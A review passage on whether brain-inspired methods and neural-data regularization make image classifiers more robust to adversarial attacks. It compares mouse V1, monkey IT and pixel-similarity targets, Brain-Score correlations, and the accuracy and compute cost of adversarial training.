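The main challenge to the mouse result comes from Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They retrained the predictors from the mouse study and compared the resulting cosine similarities with those computed directly from the images' pixel values. The two measures correlated at 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in the V1 targets.

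They then trained a ResNet-18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 as before, but with pixel similarities instead of V1 similarities. This helped somewhat against random noise and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, but not against FGSM images made to fool an ordinary network.

A cruder version of the target worked better. With a threshold $T$, usually 0.8, they replaced each pixel similarity $S_{ij}$ with

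$$S^{T}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{ij} > T \\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ij} < -T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3 therefore get targets of 1, 0 and 0. In practice, the targets are slightly less extreme than 1 and −1, because the loss would be infinite at those values.

| Test | Plain pixel targets | Thresholded pixel targets | Mouse V1 targets |
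|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Some gain | Gain similar to V1 | Gain |
| Transferred FGSM images | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Boundary Attack | Some gain | Gain similar to V1 | Gain |
| SimBA | – | No gain | No gain |

SimBA is a black-box attack that changes one pixel or wave pattern at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. The thresholded network and the mouse-trained one were about equally vulnerable to it.

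Attias and colleagues found that most of the effect occurred in the network's first convolutional layer. It learned to treat very similar pictures as slightly altered versions of one another, which is close to requiring smoothness directly. As few as 100 pictures gave a meaningful gain, and the method also worked with color images.

These experiments show that a designer can match the mouse data on several tests without recording from a mouse, but not that the pixel targets would match it under a strong attack. Attias and colleagues did not use white-box PGD or AutoAttack, and their robustness tests ran the Boundary Attack for only 50 steps by default. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had measured the original gain with white-box attacks.

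Equal robustness also doesn't prove that both targets work the same way. Plain pixel similarities did worse than the V1 targets, so the V1 targets must differ from them in some useful way, though this may be only their wider range of values, which thresholding exaggerates. The threshold was also an extra setting to tune, and Attias and colleagues accepted settings that reduced the network's clean accuracy by up to a tenth. The finding concerns mouse V1, an early visual area in an animal with blurry vision. Pixel similarity is a less plausible substitute for IT or TO, where very different pictures of the same object can produce similar responses.

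### A preference for coarse detail

Both results may occur because mouse V1 and pixel similarity push a network toward low spatial frequencies. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) used two measures to test this explanation on a ResNet-18 trained with mouse data and a VGG19 trained with monkey data.

- The half-power frequency describes the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Half of the perturbation's power lies below this frequency, so a lower value means that the attacker had to use coarser patterns.
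- The reversal frequency comes from hybrid images that combine the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another. It is the dividing line at which the network is equally likely to choose either picture's label. A lower value means that the network relies more on coarse detail.

| Network | Budget that fools half the images | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
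| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.25/255 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 2.89/255 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 1.84/255 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG19, monkey data | 2.46/255 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

The budgets are larger than in the 2019 study partly because the attack had to reach a particular wrong class, not just any. The two frequency columns use different scales.

The mouse data greatly changed both the necessary budget and the half-power frequency. The monkey data raised the budget by about a third but hardly changed the frequency, so a preference for coarse detail is a poor explanation for much of that gain. The difference between the two results fits the animals' eyesight. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree, and the pictures in the mouse experiment were 67.5 degrees high, which gives 2.7 cycles per picture. Monkey V1 neurons prefer 2.43 cycles per degree, and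 the pictures in the monkey experiment were 6.7 degrees high, which gives about 16.3 cycles per picture. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also carries other robust features.

The researchers also tried to produce the benefit without neural data. One network blurred each CIFAR-10 picture with a Gaussian filter 1.5 pixels wide before classifying it. Another kept only the 512 patterns that account for most of the variation among the training pictures. Both had about 90 percent accuracy on clean pictures, similar to the other robust networks in the comparison. The researchers describe the two networks as about as robust as that group, but the group includes both adversarially trained networks and networks trained only to handle corruptions.

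The blur stays in place during the attack and directly weakens fine perturbations. It reduces a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels to about 6 percent of its strength, but leaves 84 percent of one that repeats every 16 pixels. A network that prefers coarse detail doesn't have this filter, so the blur experiment isn't a close match for neural regularization.

A more recent conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), challenges the explanation for human data. The researchers found that guidance from later visual areas made the fMRI-guided networks rely more on low frequencies and on the "human channel," a narrow middle band that people use to recognize objects. They then trained networks to have these preferences without brain data, by filtering the images or adding noise at selected frequencies, but none of these networks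 became more robust to attack.

The abstract gives no accuracies or perturbation budgets, so it is hard to know how small an improvement the experiment could have detected. If the result holds, a preference for coarse detail is a side effect of alignment with human vision and does not cause the robustness. A side effect is plausible because increasing robustness can also make networks more brain-like. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks had spatial-frequency preferences closer to those of monkey V1 than non-robust networks did. The mouse result may still have a different cause, since the animals, pictures and networks all differed.

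### Using a model of vision, and null results

Some regularizers use a general property of brain activity and don't need recorded responses to particular pictures. If the patterns of activity in mouse visual cortex are ranked by how much they vary, the variance of the $n$th pattern falls roughly as $1/n$. This decline is slow, so the variation is spread over many patterns. In 2020, Nassar and others trained networks to follow the same rule. According to Pirlot and colleagues, this improved resistance to attack, but only on handwritten digits. The rate at which variance declines is one statistic that could still help after shuffling, because assigning responses to the wrong pictures doesn't change it.

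Bansal and Kancharla, in *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a mathematical model of the LGN. Their method pushes the network's gradients to follow image structures that the LGN model emphasizes, and adds a term for stability under noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 35 percent accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 23 percent under AutoAttack. The 12-point difference shows that the PGD test was too weak, but 23 percent is still far above what an ordinary network achieves.

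Their preliminary ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 43 to 48 percent, but Piper and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.2 percent at that budget, so the 43 percent baseline must have had some other protection or faced a much weaker attack. Penalizing gradients can make a network smoother by itself, so a useful control would keep the gradient penalty but replace the LGN model with a plain edge filter.

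*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Through Pretraining on Neural Data*, a 2025 Stanford student report by Liu, found a clear null result. Liu took a network that predicted the activity of 32 neurons in mouse visual cortex during natural movies, froze it, and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on its features. Under AutoAttack, every version had zero robust accuracy except a simple linear classifier, which also had one of the lowest clean accuracies.

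Liu suggests that 32 neurons may be too few and that the predictor may have missed the relevant computations, since its output correlated with the real activity at only 0.3. Some versions also gave the classifier the original image, so it could ignore the neural features. The benchmark Liu followed uses a budget of 8/255. The mouse-regularized network of Li and colleagues would probably also score close to zero at that budget, because changes of less than one brightness step fooled it half the time. Liu's result therefore agrees with the earlier evidence that any gain from mouse data is small. Tests at 0.5/255 and 1/255 would show whether Liu's method also produced a small gain.

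### An experiment that would settle the question

The decisive experiment would train the same network on each of these targets in one study: mouse V1, monkey V1 and IT, human TO, shuffled responses, random numbers, an untrained network, an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and plain and thresholded pixel similarities. Two more networks would train without a second objective, one on ordinary pictures and one on blurred ones. The study would use the same pictures for all the networks and test the readout at several layers.

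Each target would get the same number of tuning runs. The researchers would set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy in advance, such as one percentage point, and use validation images to choose the most robust setting within that limit. They would then train at least ten networks per target from different random starts and attack them with AutoAttack and long PGD runs at perturbation budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Networks trained with brain data would have to be more robust than those trained with the best non-brain target, since beating shuffled responses is too easy.

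For the mouse data, the researchers could also divide the neural similarities into a part that pixels predict and a remainder:

$$S^{\text{neural}}_{ij} = a + b\,S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} + R_{ij}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a straight line, and $R_{ij}$ holds the remaining variation, about 31 percent. Some of that is prediction error, so the researchers would first use the pictures shown repeatedly to check how much of $R$ recurs in the recordings. They would then train one network on the pixel part, one on $R$, and one on a shuffled copy of $R$. If the network trained on $R$ were no more robust than the one trained on the shuffled copy, the mouse recordings would have contributed nothing measurable beyond the pixels. If it were more robust, the gain would have to come from something in the neural responses that a straight-line fit to pixel similarity misses. Repeating the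 division with blurred or thresholded pixels would narrow down what that is.

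## Using brain-likeness scores to predict robustness

Researchers have also scored how well existing networks match recorded brain activity and tested whether the high scorers resist attacks better. If they do, designers could use the score to choose between architectures before building a defense. The first such comparison found a strong link between the score and robustness, but later and larger ones found a weak link or none.

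### How a score works

Most scores for single brain areas come from a regression.

1. Show the same pictures to an animal and to the network, and average each neuron's response over repeated presentations.
2. Take one layer of the network and fit a weighted sum of its units that predicts each neuron's response.
3. Use the fitted weights to predict responses to pictures left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
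4. Correct the result for noise in the recordings.
5. Repeat for other layers and keep the best one.

A layer may have hundreds of thousands of units, while a dataset may have only a few hundred pictures, so an ordinary regression could fit any set of responses perfectly. Researchers therefore use partial least squares, which first compresses the units into a few combinations that vary with the neurons' responses. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* describes this as the standard procedure.

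The correction in step 4 is needed because even a perfect model can't predict random variation. Let $r$ be the correlation from step 3, and let $h$ be the correlation between a neuron's average responses in two halves of the repeats. A common version of the score is

$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h} \qquad\qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{r^2}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ estimates how reliable the full average is. If $r$ and $h$ are both 0.6, then $\rho$ is 0.75 and the network explains 0.36/0.75, or 48 percent, of the variance that any model could explain.

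Brain-Score, a public platform that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, collects many such tests. Its neural benchmarks cover V1, V2, V4 and IT. Some use regression, while others compare similarities between pictures or check a single property, such as which orientations the units prefer. Brain-Score also has behavioral benchmarks, which compare a network's answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks, which measure accuracy on ordinary, damaged or unusual pictures.

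A network can score very well on a regression and still be easy to attack. Suppose a neuron's response is $w \cdot x$, with a standard deviation of 1 over natural pictures, and the network computes

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + 10\,u \cdot x$$

where $u$ is a fine pattern of length 1, perpendicular to $w$. If natural pictures vary along $u$ with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the extra term adds an error of 0.1, and the network still explains about 99 percent of the variance. But an attacker who adds a change of L2 length 0.5 along $u$ shifts the output by five standard deviations. Spread over a 224-pixel color picture, that change is about a third of a brightness step.

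### The first correlation

In their VOneNet paper, Dapello and colleagues scored 30 networks on how well they matched V1 and measured their accuracy under very small attacks. The V1 scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85, so V1 fit accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in accuracy. Without the three adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.73 and V1 fit accounted for 53 percent.

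With 27 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.48 to 0.87. The interval assumes the networks are independent, but networks from the same family resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the correlation was strong enough to suggest that a better model of V1 would make a network more robust.

VOneNet is a counterexample. Removing its noise made it much less robust, as described earlier, but hardly changed its V1 fit. This is probably because step 1 of the scoring procedure averages out the variation between repeats and step 4 corrects for what remains, so a model's noise adds almost nothing to its score.

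### Larger tests

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran a much larger comparison to examine whether more human-like models are more secure. The paper's first version covered 118 networks, and an expanded workshop version covered 144 networks and 105 Brain-Score benchmarks. They averaged each network's scores within each class of benchmark and measured its accuracy on ImageNet pictures under AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage of the variation in robust accuracy that each average explained in the expanded version.

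| Benchmarks | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioral | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, which matched the smallest in the VOneNet study, neural scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness, and engineering scores explained twice as much. At a budget of one brightness step, none of the three relationships was statistically significant.

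Averaging over benchmarks can hide one that helps predict robustness. About two thirds of the neural benchmarks concern V1, and most of those test single properties, so the neural average does not closely match the V1 regression of Dapello and colleagues. In the first version, regressions on V1 and V2 responses to textures were among the neural benchmarks most strongly correlated with robust accuracy. In the expanded version, only the V2 regression still stood out at 1/255, and scores based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations.

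Hoak and colleagues call some individual benchmarks strong predictors of robustness, but the color scale on their correlation chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4. If that scale covers all the values, no benchmark explains more than about 16 percent of the variation in networks' robustness rankings. The chart contains 315 correlations, and about 16 of them would look significant by chance if the benchmarks were unrelated to robustness.

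Among the engineering benchmarks, the best predictors at 1/255 were tests of shape bias, which measure how often a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different object. Hoak and colleagues conclude that processing shape and texture as people do makes networks more robust. They also found that robust networks formed a tight cluster when grouped by benchmark scores. But their collection includes adversarially trained networks, and the same pattern would appear if adversarial training made networks robust and separately changed how they handle texture. Repeating the analysis without those networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

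The collection also leaves out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack failed to run on them. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overestimated these networks' robustness. The failed runs are weak evidence for that, since attacks with many more noise draws had only slightly lowered VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used a score based only on the information that helps tell two categories apart. For boats and planes, for example, they found the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates the two categories, then used it to place every picture on a scale from "boat" to "plane." They did the same for a network's last layer before the classifier. The score is the correlation between the two scales within a category, so it is high if the boats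 closest to the "plane" end of the monkey's scale are also closest to that end of the network's scale. They averaged the score over all pairs of eight categories and corrected it for noise.

The neural data came from V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons from each animal and 3,200 pictures.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
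| 9 adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more similar to one another, even across architectures, but not more similar to monkeys. Their match to the monkeys fell from 0.29 to 0.27, a small drop compared with the spread among networks, so it is safer to say that robust training did not help than that it hurt. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). The benchmark of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals, so it could change with more recordings.

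Reznik and colleagues looked for a link with human judgments instead of neural data. Agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent across the 17 robust networks not used to make their ambiguous images, and did not correlate significantly with accuracy under PGD, clean accuracy or network size. They also tested each of the four networks used to make the images on images made with the other three. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people more often than Swin-L, the most robust.

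They point out that adversarial training constrains a network's behavior only on images close to natural ones. Their images were farther away. People still mostly agreed on how to label them, but training had not taught the networks where the boundaries between categories should be in that region.

### How the choice of models, budget and benchmark changes the result

A few unusual networks can create a correlation. If 27 ordinary networks showed no relation between brain fit and robustness, adding three adversarially trained networks that lie four standard deviations above the ordinary average on both would produce a correlation of about 0.6 across all 30. Dapello and colleagues rightly repeated their analysis without their three adversarially trained networks. The correlation was still 0.73, so those networks did not produce the whole effect.

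A narrow selection can also hide a real correlation. Suppose brain fit and robustness correlate at 0.6 across all networks, and a researcher studies only a group in which robustness varies a quarter as much. The expected correlation in that group is

$$r' = \frac{0.25 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2 + (0.25 \times 0.6)^2}} \approx 0.18$$

This is a problem for Reznik and colleagues' comparison, because all 17 of its networks came from the 24 most robust on a public ranking. With so few networks, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.48 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. Their result therefore rules out a strong link among the most robust networks, but not a moderate one across all networks.

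The perturbation budget matters because robust accuracy can't fall below zero. At 1/1020, ordinary networks still differ in robust accuracy, partly because some are more accurate even without an attack. At 1/255, most of them are close to zero, so there is little variation for a brain-likeness score to predict. This probably contributes to the decline across the columns of Hoak and colleagues' table. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, any correlation would mainly show whether the score separates adversarially trained networks from the rest.

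The two versions of Hoak and colleagues' study show how sensitive the results are to the choice of networks. In the first, neural scores explained up to 13 percent of the variation and were significant at all three budgets. In the second, which had 26 more networks overall, they explained up to 9 percent and were not significant at 1/255. The first version described correlations with neural benchmarks as fairly stable across budgets and those with engineering benchmarks as scattered, while the second reported the opposite. The second version also used rank correlations instead of ordinary ones for individual benchmarks, which may explain some of the change.

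### Ordinary and robust versions of the same network

Comparing two versions of a network that differ only in training avoids many of these problems. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* made this comparison for two architectures and found that the adversarially trained versions predicted macaque V1 responses significantly better than the ordinary ones.

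Guo, Lee and colleagues found something similar for IT. To attack the monkey's neurons, they first needed a network that resembled IT as closely as possible, so they compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training on three criteria: overall similarity to IT, accuracy in predicting its responses, and whether perturbations made for a layer of the network also affected real neurons. One layer of the network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 2 did best on all three.

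*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, with versions adversarially trained at 2/255 or 4/255. For each version, a linear decoder learned to turn a person's fMRI signal into CLIP's description of the picture the person saw, a list of 768 numbers. The decoder's output was then used to find that picture among others. Decoding with the best robust version found the right picture on the first try 13 percent more often, in relative terms, than decoding with ordinary CLIP.

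Adversarial training might make CLIP's features easier to decode by removing faint details that nobody could recover from fMRI, without making the features more brain-like. Bok and colleagues partly address this with a test that needs no decoder. They measured how similar pictures were to one another in the fMRI signal and in each version of CLIP, then compared the two. The robust versions matched the fMRI signal better on this test too. This seems to contradict the negative correlations that Hoak and colleagues found for fMRI benchmarks, but the networks in Hoak's study differed in architecture and training data as well as robustness, and any of these could affect the match.

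An ordinary regression can also miss a difference between two versions of a network. Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) found that a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one predicted macaque IT about equally well across a wide range of natural pictures. According to Reznik and colleagues, later work by Prince and others found that images designed with robust networks gave stronger control over real neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies the same idea to models of brain responses, testing whether models with equal prediction scores react in the same way to slightly perturbed pictures. It reports brain-like reactions in robust models but not in standard ones.

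Measuring the response to small changes is therefore more informative than measuring fit on natural pictures, because attacks exploit those responses. But these comparisons all measure brain-likeness after adversarial training, so they give neuroscientists a reason to prefer robust networks as models of vision. Engineers instead need evidence that making a network more brain-like will make it more robust, and getting it requires the kind of training experiments described earlier.

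### Predicting the network from the brain

Because an ordinary regression can ignore some units, a network can score well while relying on many that have no counterpart in the brain. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) proposed reversing the regression, using responses from macaque IT to predict the activity of each unit in the network. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. According to SciTechDaily, the study's images included 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylized versions of the same objects.

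Networks that explained about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained units that IT could not predict. One monkey's neurons predicted another's about equally well in both directions, so limits of the recordings don't fully explain this. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT can predict "common" and the rest "unique". The common units were better at predicting human behavior.

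Muzellec and Kar list adversarial robustness, the training objective and the number of features among the factors that influence reverse predictivity. The CLIP experiment also predicted a network's responses from brain activity, and the robust versions were easier to predict, although it used human fMRI instead of single neurons. One hypothesis is that attacks work mainly through the unique units. To test it, a researcher could train one classifier on the common units and another on an equal number of unique units, match their clean accuracy, and run the same PGD attack on both. If the common-unit classifier were no more robust than the other, reverse predictivity would be no better a guide to robustness than an ordinary regression.

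### Sensitive neurons in IT

A high IT score is only useful for defense if IT itself is robust. Guo and colleagues measured this with the largest change in a site's response that they could produce within a budget, compared with its usual variation:

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that site's responses to many clean pictures. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks.

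All the recorded sites were sensitive, so the result did not come from a few unusual neurons. At an L2 length of 1, people were 51 percent accurate at telling whether a clean and an altered picture differed, and guessing would give 50 percent. At a length of 10, the altered pictures drove sites to 310 spikes per second on average, well above the 216 that their preferred categories produced, yet the pictures usually did not look like those categories. The paper gives two figures for the average change needed to reverse a site's category preference. The text puts it slightly above 2.5, while a caption gives 4.0 and attributes 2.5 to one example site. The caption is more specific and probably right, which would put the average at about 2.6 brightness steps per pixel value.

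Random noise affected the sites much less, which helps explain why earlier experiments had missed this sensitivity. The comparison with robust networks is also biased in IT's favor, because the researchers could attack the artificial units with exact gradients and keep the best of 100 attempts, which they could not do with the monkey.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accept the experiment but dispute what it means for perception. They argue that the robustness of individual neurons does not determine whether the whole system is robust. For example, if a later brain area averages 10,000 independently varying sites, shifting one site by one standard deviation moves the average by only a hundredth of the average's standard deviation. Small shifts in all the sites at once would add up, as in the earlier example of pooled noisy units.

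Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation for one site at a time, so their results don't show how much a single perturbation could change the whole population's response. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled, which nobody tested. If they are right, IT must spread information about an object's category over many neurons, and a recording of a few sites may capture little of it. Lonnqvist and colleagues recommend judging models more by behavior and collecting much larger recordings.

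The sensitivity of single sites limits what a network could gain from copying IT. If the brain's protection comes from how neurons work together, the training objective should match the responses of the whole population, for example by reproducing which pictures evoke similar responses. The recordings should also include responses to slightly altered pictures, as those of Guo and colleagues did.

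The next experiment should attack all the recorded sites together. Researchers could train a decoder to read an object's category from those sites, search for image perturbations that fool the decoder, and have the monkey report what it sees. If the decoder fails but the monkey still answers correctly, the monkey's robustness must come from neurons outside the recording or from a later area, and a network trained on the recorded sites would not gain it.

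## Comparing the defenses with adversarial training on strength and cost

Adversarial training already makes networks more robust without neuroscience. A brain-inspired defense is therefore worth building only if it is stronger, needs fewer resources, or adds to the robustness that adversarial training provides.

### Making the comparison fair

The brain-inspired network and the adversarially trained network should be compared using the same dataset, architecture, norm and perturbation budget, and each should face an attack adapted to it. Researchers should report clean accuracy and computation alongside robust accuracy.

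Architecture and training data can change robust accuracy by more than most brain-inspired components do. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the public ranking RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 52.5 percent robust accuracy, a similar network trained on 100 million synthetic images with 58.5 percent, and a much larger network with 73.7 percent. A ResNet-18 with a biological component is therefore best compared with another ResNet-18.

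Training against larger attacks also usually reduces clean accuracy more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower for networks trained against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, and 3.5 points lower for those trained against L2 attacks of length 0.5, equivalent to about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.

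If a defense takes five times as long to classify a picture, it should be compared with an adversarially trained network large enough to take just as long.

### The current standings

On April 2, 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was still the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 93.68 percent clean and 73.71 percent robust accuracy. In a February 2026 copy of the *RobustBench* model list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the top ImageNet model at a perturbation size of 4/255 is a Swin-L transformer trained with a method called MIMIR. It has 78.62 percent clean and 59.68 percent robust accuracy, while the best ResNet-50 has 64.02 percent clean and 34.96 percent robust accuracy.

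Bunzel reports higher records of 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 and 62.12 percent on ImageNet. Both were set by networks with an added component called MeanSparse, and both fell below the leaders' scores under stronger attacks. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind current research.

Most brain-inspired defenses are ineligible for the RobustBench ranking, which accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying and run no optimization loop. These rules exclude VOneNet because it adds noise, LCA layers because they compute their outputs by running an optimization loop, and spiking networks because their true gradients are zero. A network trained to match brain recordings meets all three conditions.

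### Results at or near the standard budgets

The table shows the percentage of images that brain-inspired defenses classified correctly at or near the standard budgets. The fifth column gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from the same study, except in the ImageNet row, which uses the best ResNet-50 on RobustBench. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

The mouse-feature row comes from Liu's student project, whose convolutional classifiers matched an ordinary network's 84 percent clean accuracy when they also received the original image. The method in the last row combines adversarial training with random competition between small groups of units. Its result comes from HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a list of published results.

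| Defense | Test | Clean | Attacked | Adversarial training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.7 | 9.5 | 31.5 | PGD with averaged gradients |
| Retina, LGN and V1 front end | ImageNet, 4/255 | 70.4 | 3.0 | 35.0 | PGD with averaged gradients |
| Retinal sampling | CIFAR-10, 12.8/255 | – | About 0 | 31.3 | Five-step PGD |
| Several resolutions with CrossMax | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 10.9 | – | Adapted attack |
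| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.3 | 0 | 43.6 | Adapted attack |
| Spiking network, MPD-SGR | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.6 | 20.6 | – | Seven-step PGD; unconfirmed |
| Classifier on mouse-trained features | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 84 | 0 | – | AutoAttack |
| Regularizer based on an LGN model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 23 | – | AutoAttack |
| Oscillating units | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.8 | 70.6 | – | Untested claim |
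| Feedback plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | Weak attack on the loop |
| Random local competition plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.3 | 82.6 | – | Untested claim |

Sparse coding, Predify and co-training on brain recordings have no row because their studies measured robustness in other ways or at smaller budgets.

In every row with both an adapted attack and an adversarially trained counterpart, adversarial training scores far higher. The two highest scores come from randomized networks, and Su and Kempe's results showed that AutoAttack is unreliable on such networks. The 82.6 percent score would beat the RobustBench record by almost nine points with a smaller network, so it needs a test with many random draws and an attack that can handle the jumps in output when the winning unit changes. The oscillating-unit results in *Neither Adversarial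 Training Nor Purification* need similar scrutiny.

### What each defense costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch. Adversarial training with 10-step PGD makes ten of each to find the perturbations and one more of each to update the weights, or 11 in total. It takes a little less than 11 times the computation, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights.

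If a forward pass, finding the pixel gradients, and finding the weight gradients each take one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and ten attack steps take 20. The TRADES method trains on both the clean and the attacked images, which adds 6 units. The total of 26 units is 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary step, close to the ninefold increase that Bartoldson and colleagues give for their training.

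The table compares costs with those of an ordinary network. These are estimates from the number of passes, not measured running times.

| Method | Training | Classifying one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ten steps | About 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, one step | About 2 | 1 |
| Fixed V1 front end | 1, plus the filters | 1, plus the filters |
| Five fixations with R-Blur | 1, plus the blur | 5, plus the blur and gaze prediction |
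| Two feedback iterations in CNN-F | About 5 | About 5 |
| Co-training on brain data | About 2, plus the recordings | 1 |

Single-step, or fast, adversarial training removes much of the training-compute advantage of a biological front end. In the list by Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way keeps 26.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of 4/255, compared with 3.0 percent for EVNet. But its clean accuracy is 55.6 percent, nearly 15 points below EVNet's.

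Fast training can also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step with ten-step training on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. At the smallest budget, accuracy was 22.7 percent with one step and 23.8 percent with ten. At the largest, it was zero with one step and 4.1 percent with ten, while a modified single-step method kept 3.5 percent. Adding a second step is sometimes enough to fix the problem. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest transformer was less robust than a medium-sized one until the researchers trained it with two attack steps.

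A defense that slows down classification can use more compute over its lifetime than adversarial training. Suppose classifying a picture once takes 1 unit of compute, and ordinary ImageNet training takes 3 units each time it processes a picture. Training on 1.28 million pictures 90 times then takes about 350 million units. Adversarial training that takes nine times as much compute adds about 2.8 billion units. A defense that processes each picture five times instead of once during classification adds 4 units per picture, so it uses more compute than adversarial training after about 700 million classifications.

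Noise also makes a network harder to test. Piper and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of 64 attack steps, so each image required 640 gradient computations instead of 64.

Neural recordings require laboratory work that is hard to convert into computing time. For the data that Liu used, researchers surgically inserted a probe into a mouse's visual cortex, let the animal get used to the set-up, and tracked its eyes while it watched hours of film. They then separated the signals of individual neurons and discarded the unreliable neurons, which left 32. Other groups can reuse such data, as Jain and colleagues did, so each new study reduces the amount of laboratory work per network.

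### How far more computation can go

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how adversarial training improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$.

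They used the fit to choose the sizes and matched the previous record with 20 percent less training computation. They then beat it by about three points with a larger network, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. The fit predicts that even with unlimited perfect data, robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, about the same as their estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

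Extrapolating a billionfold from small networks is very rough, but it supports the search for better architectures. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better architectures and training algorithms, not just more computation. A biological component could be one such improvement if it lowered the loss with the same amount of computation.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against random changes, masks, altered objects, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much data cut the success rate of these attacks by 3.2 percent on average, and a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4 percent. Because of the attacks used, the results are little evidence of how well the models resist the worst change an attacker can make within a small size limit.

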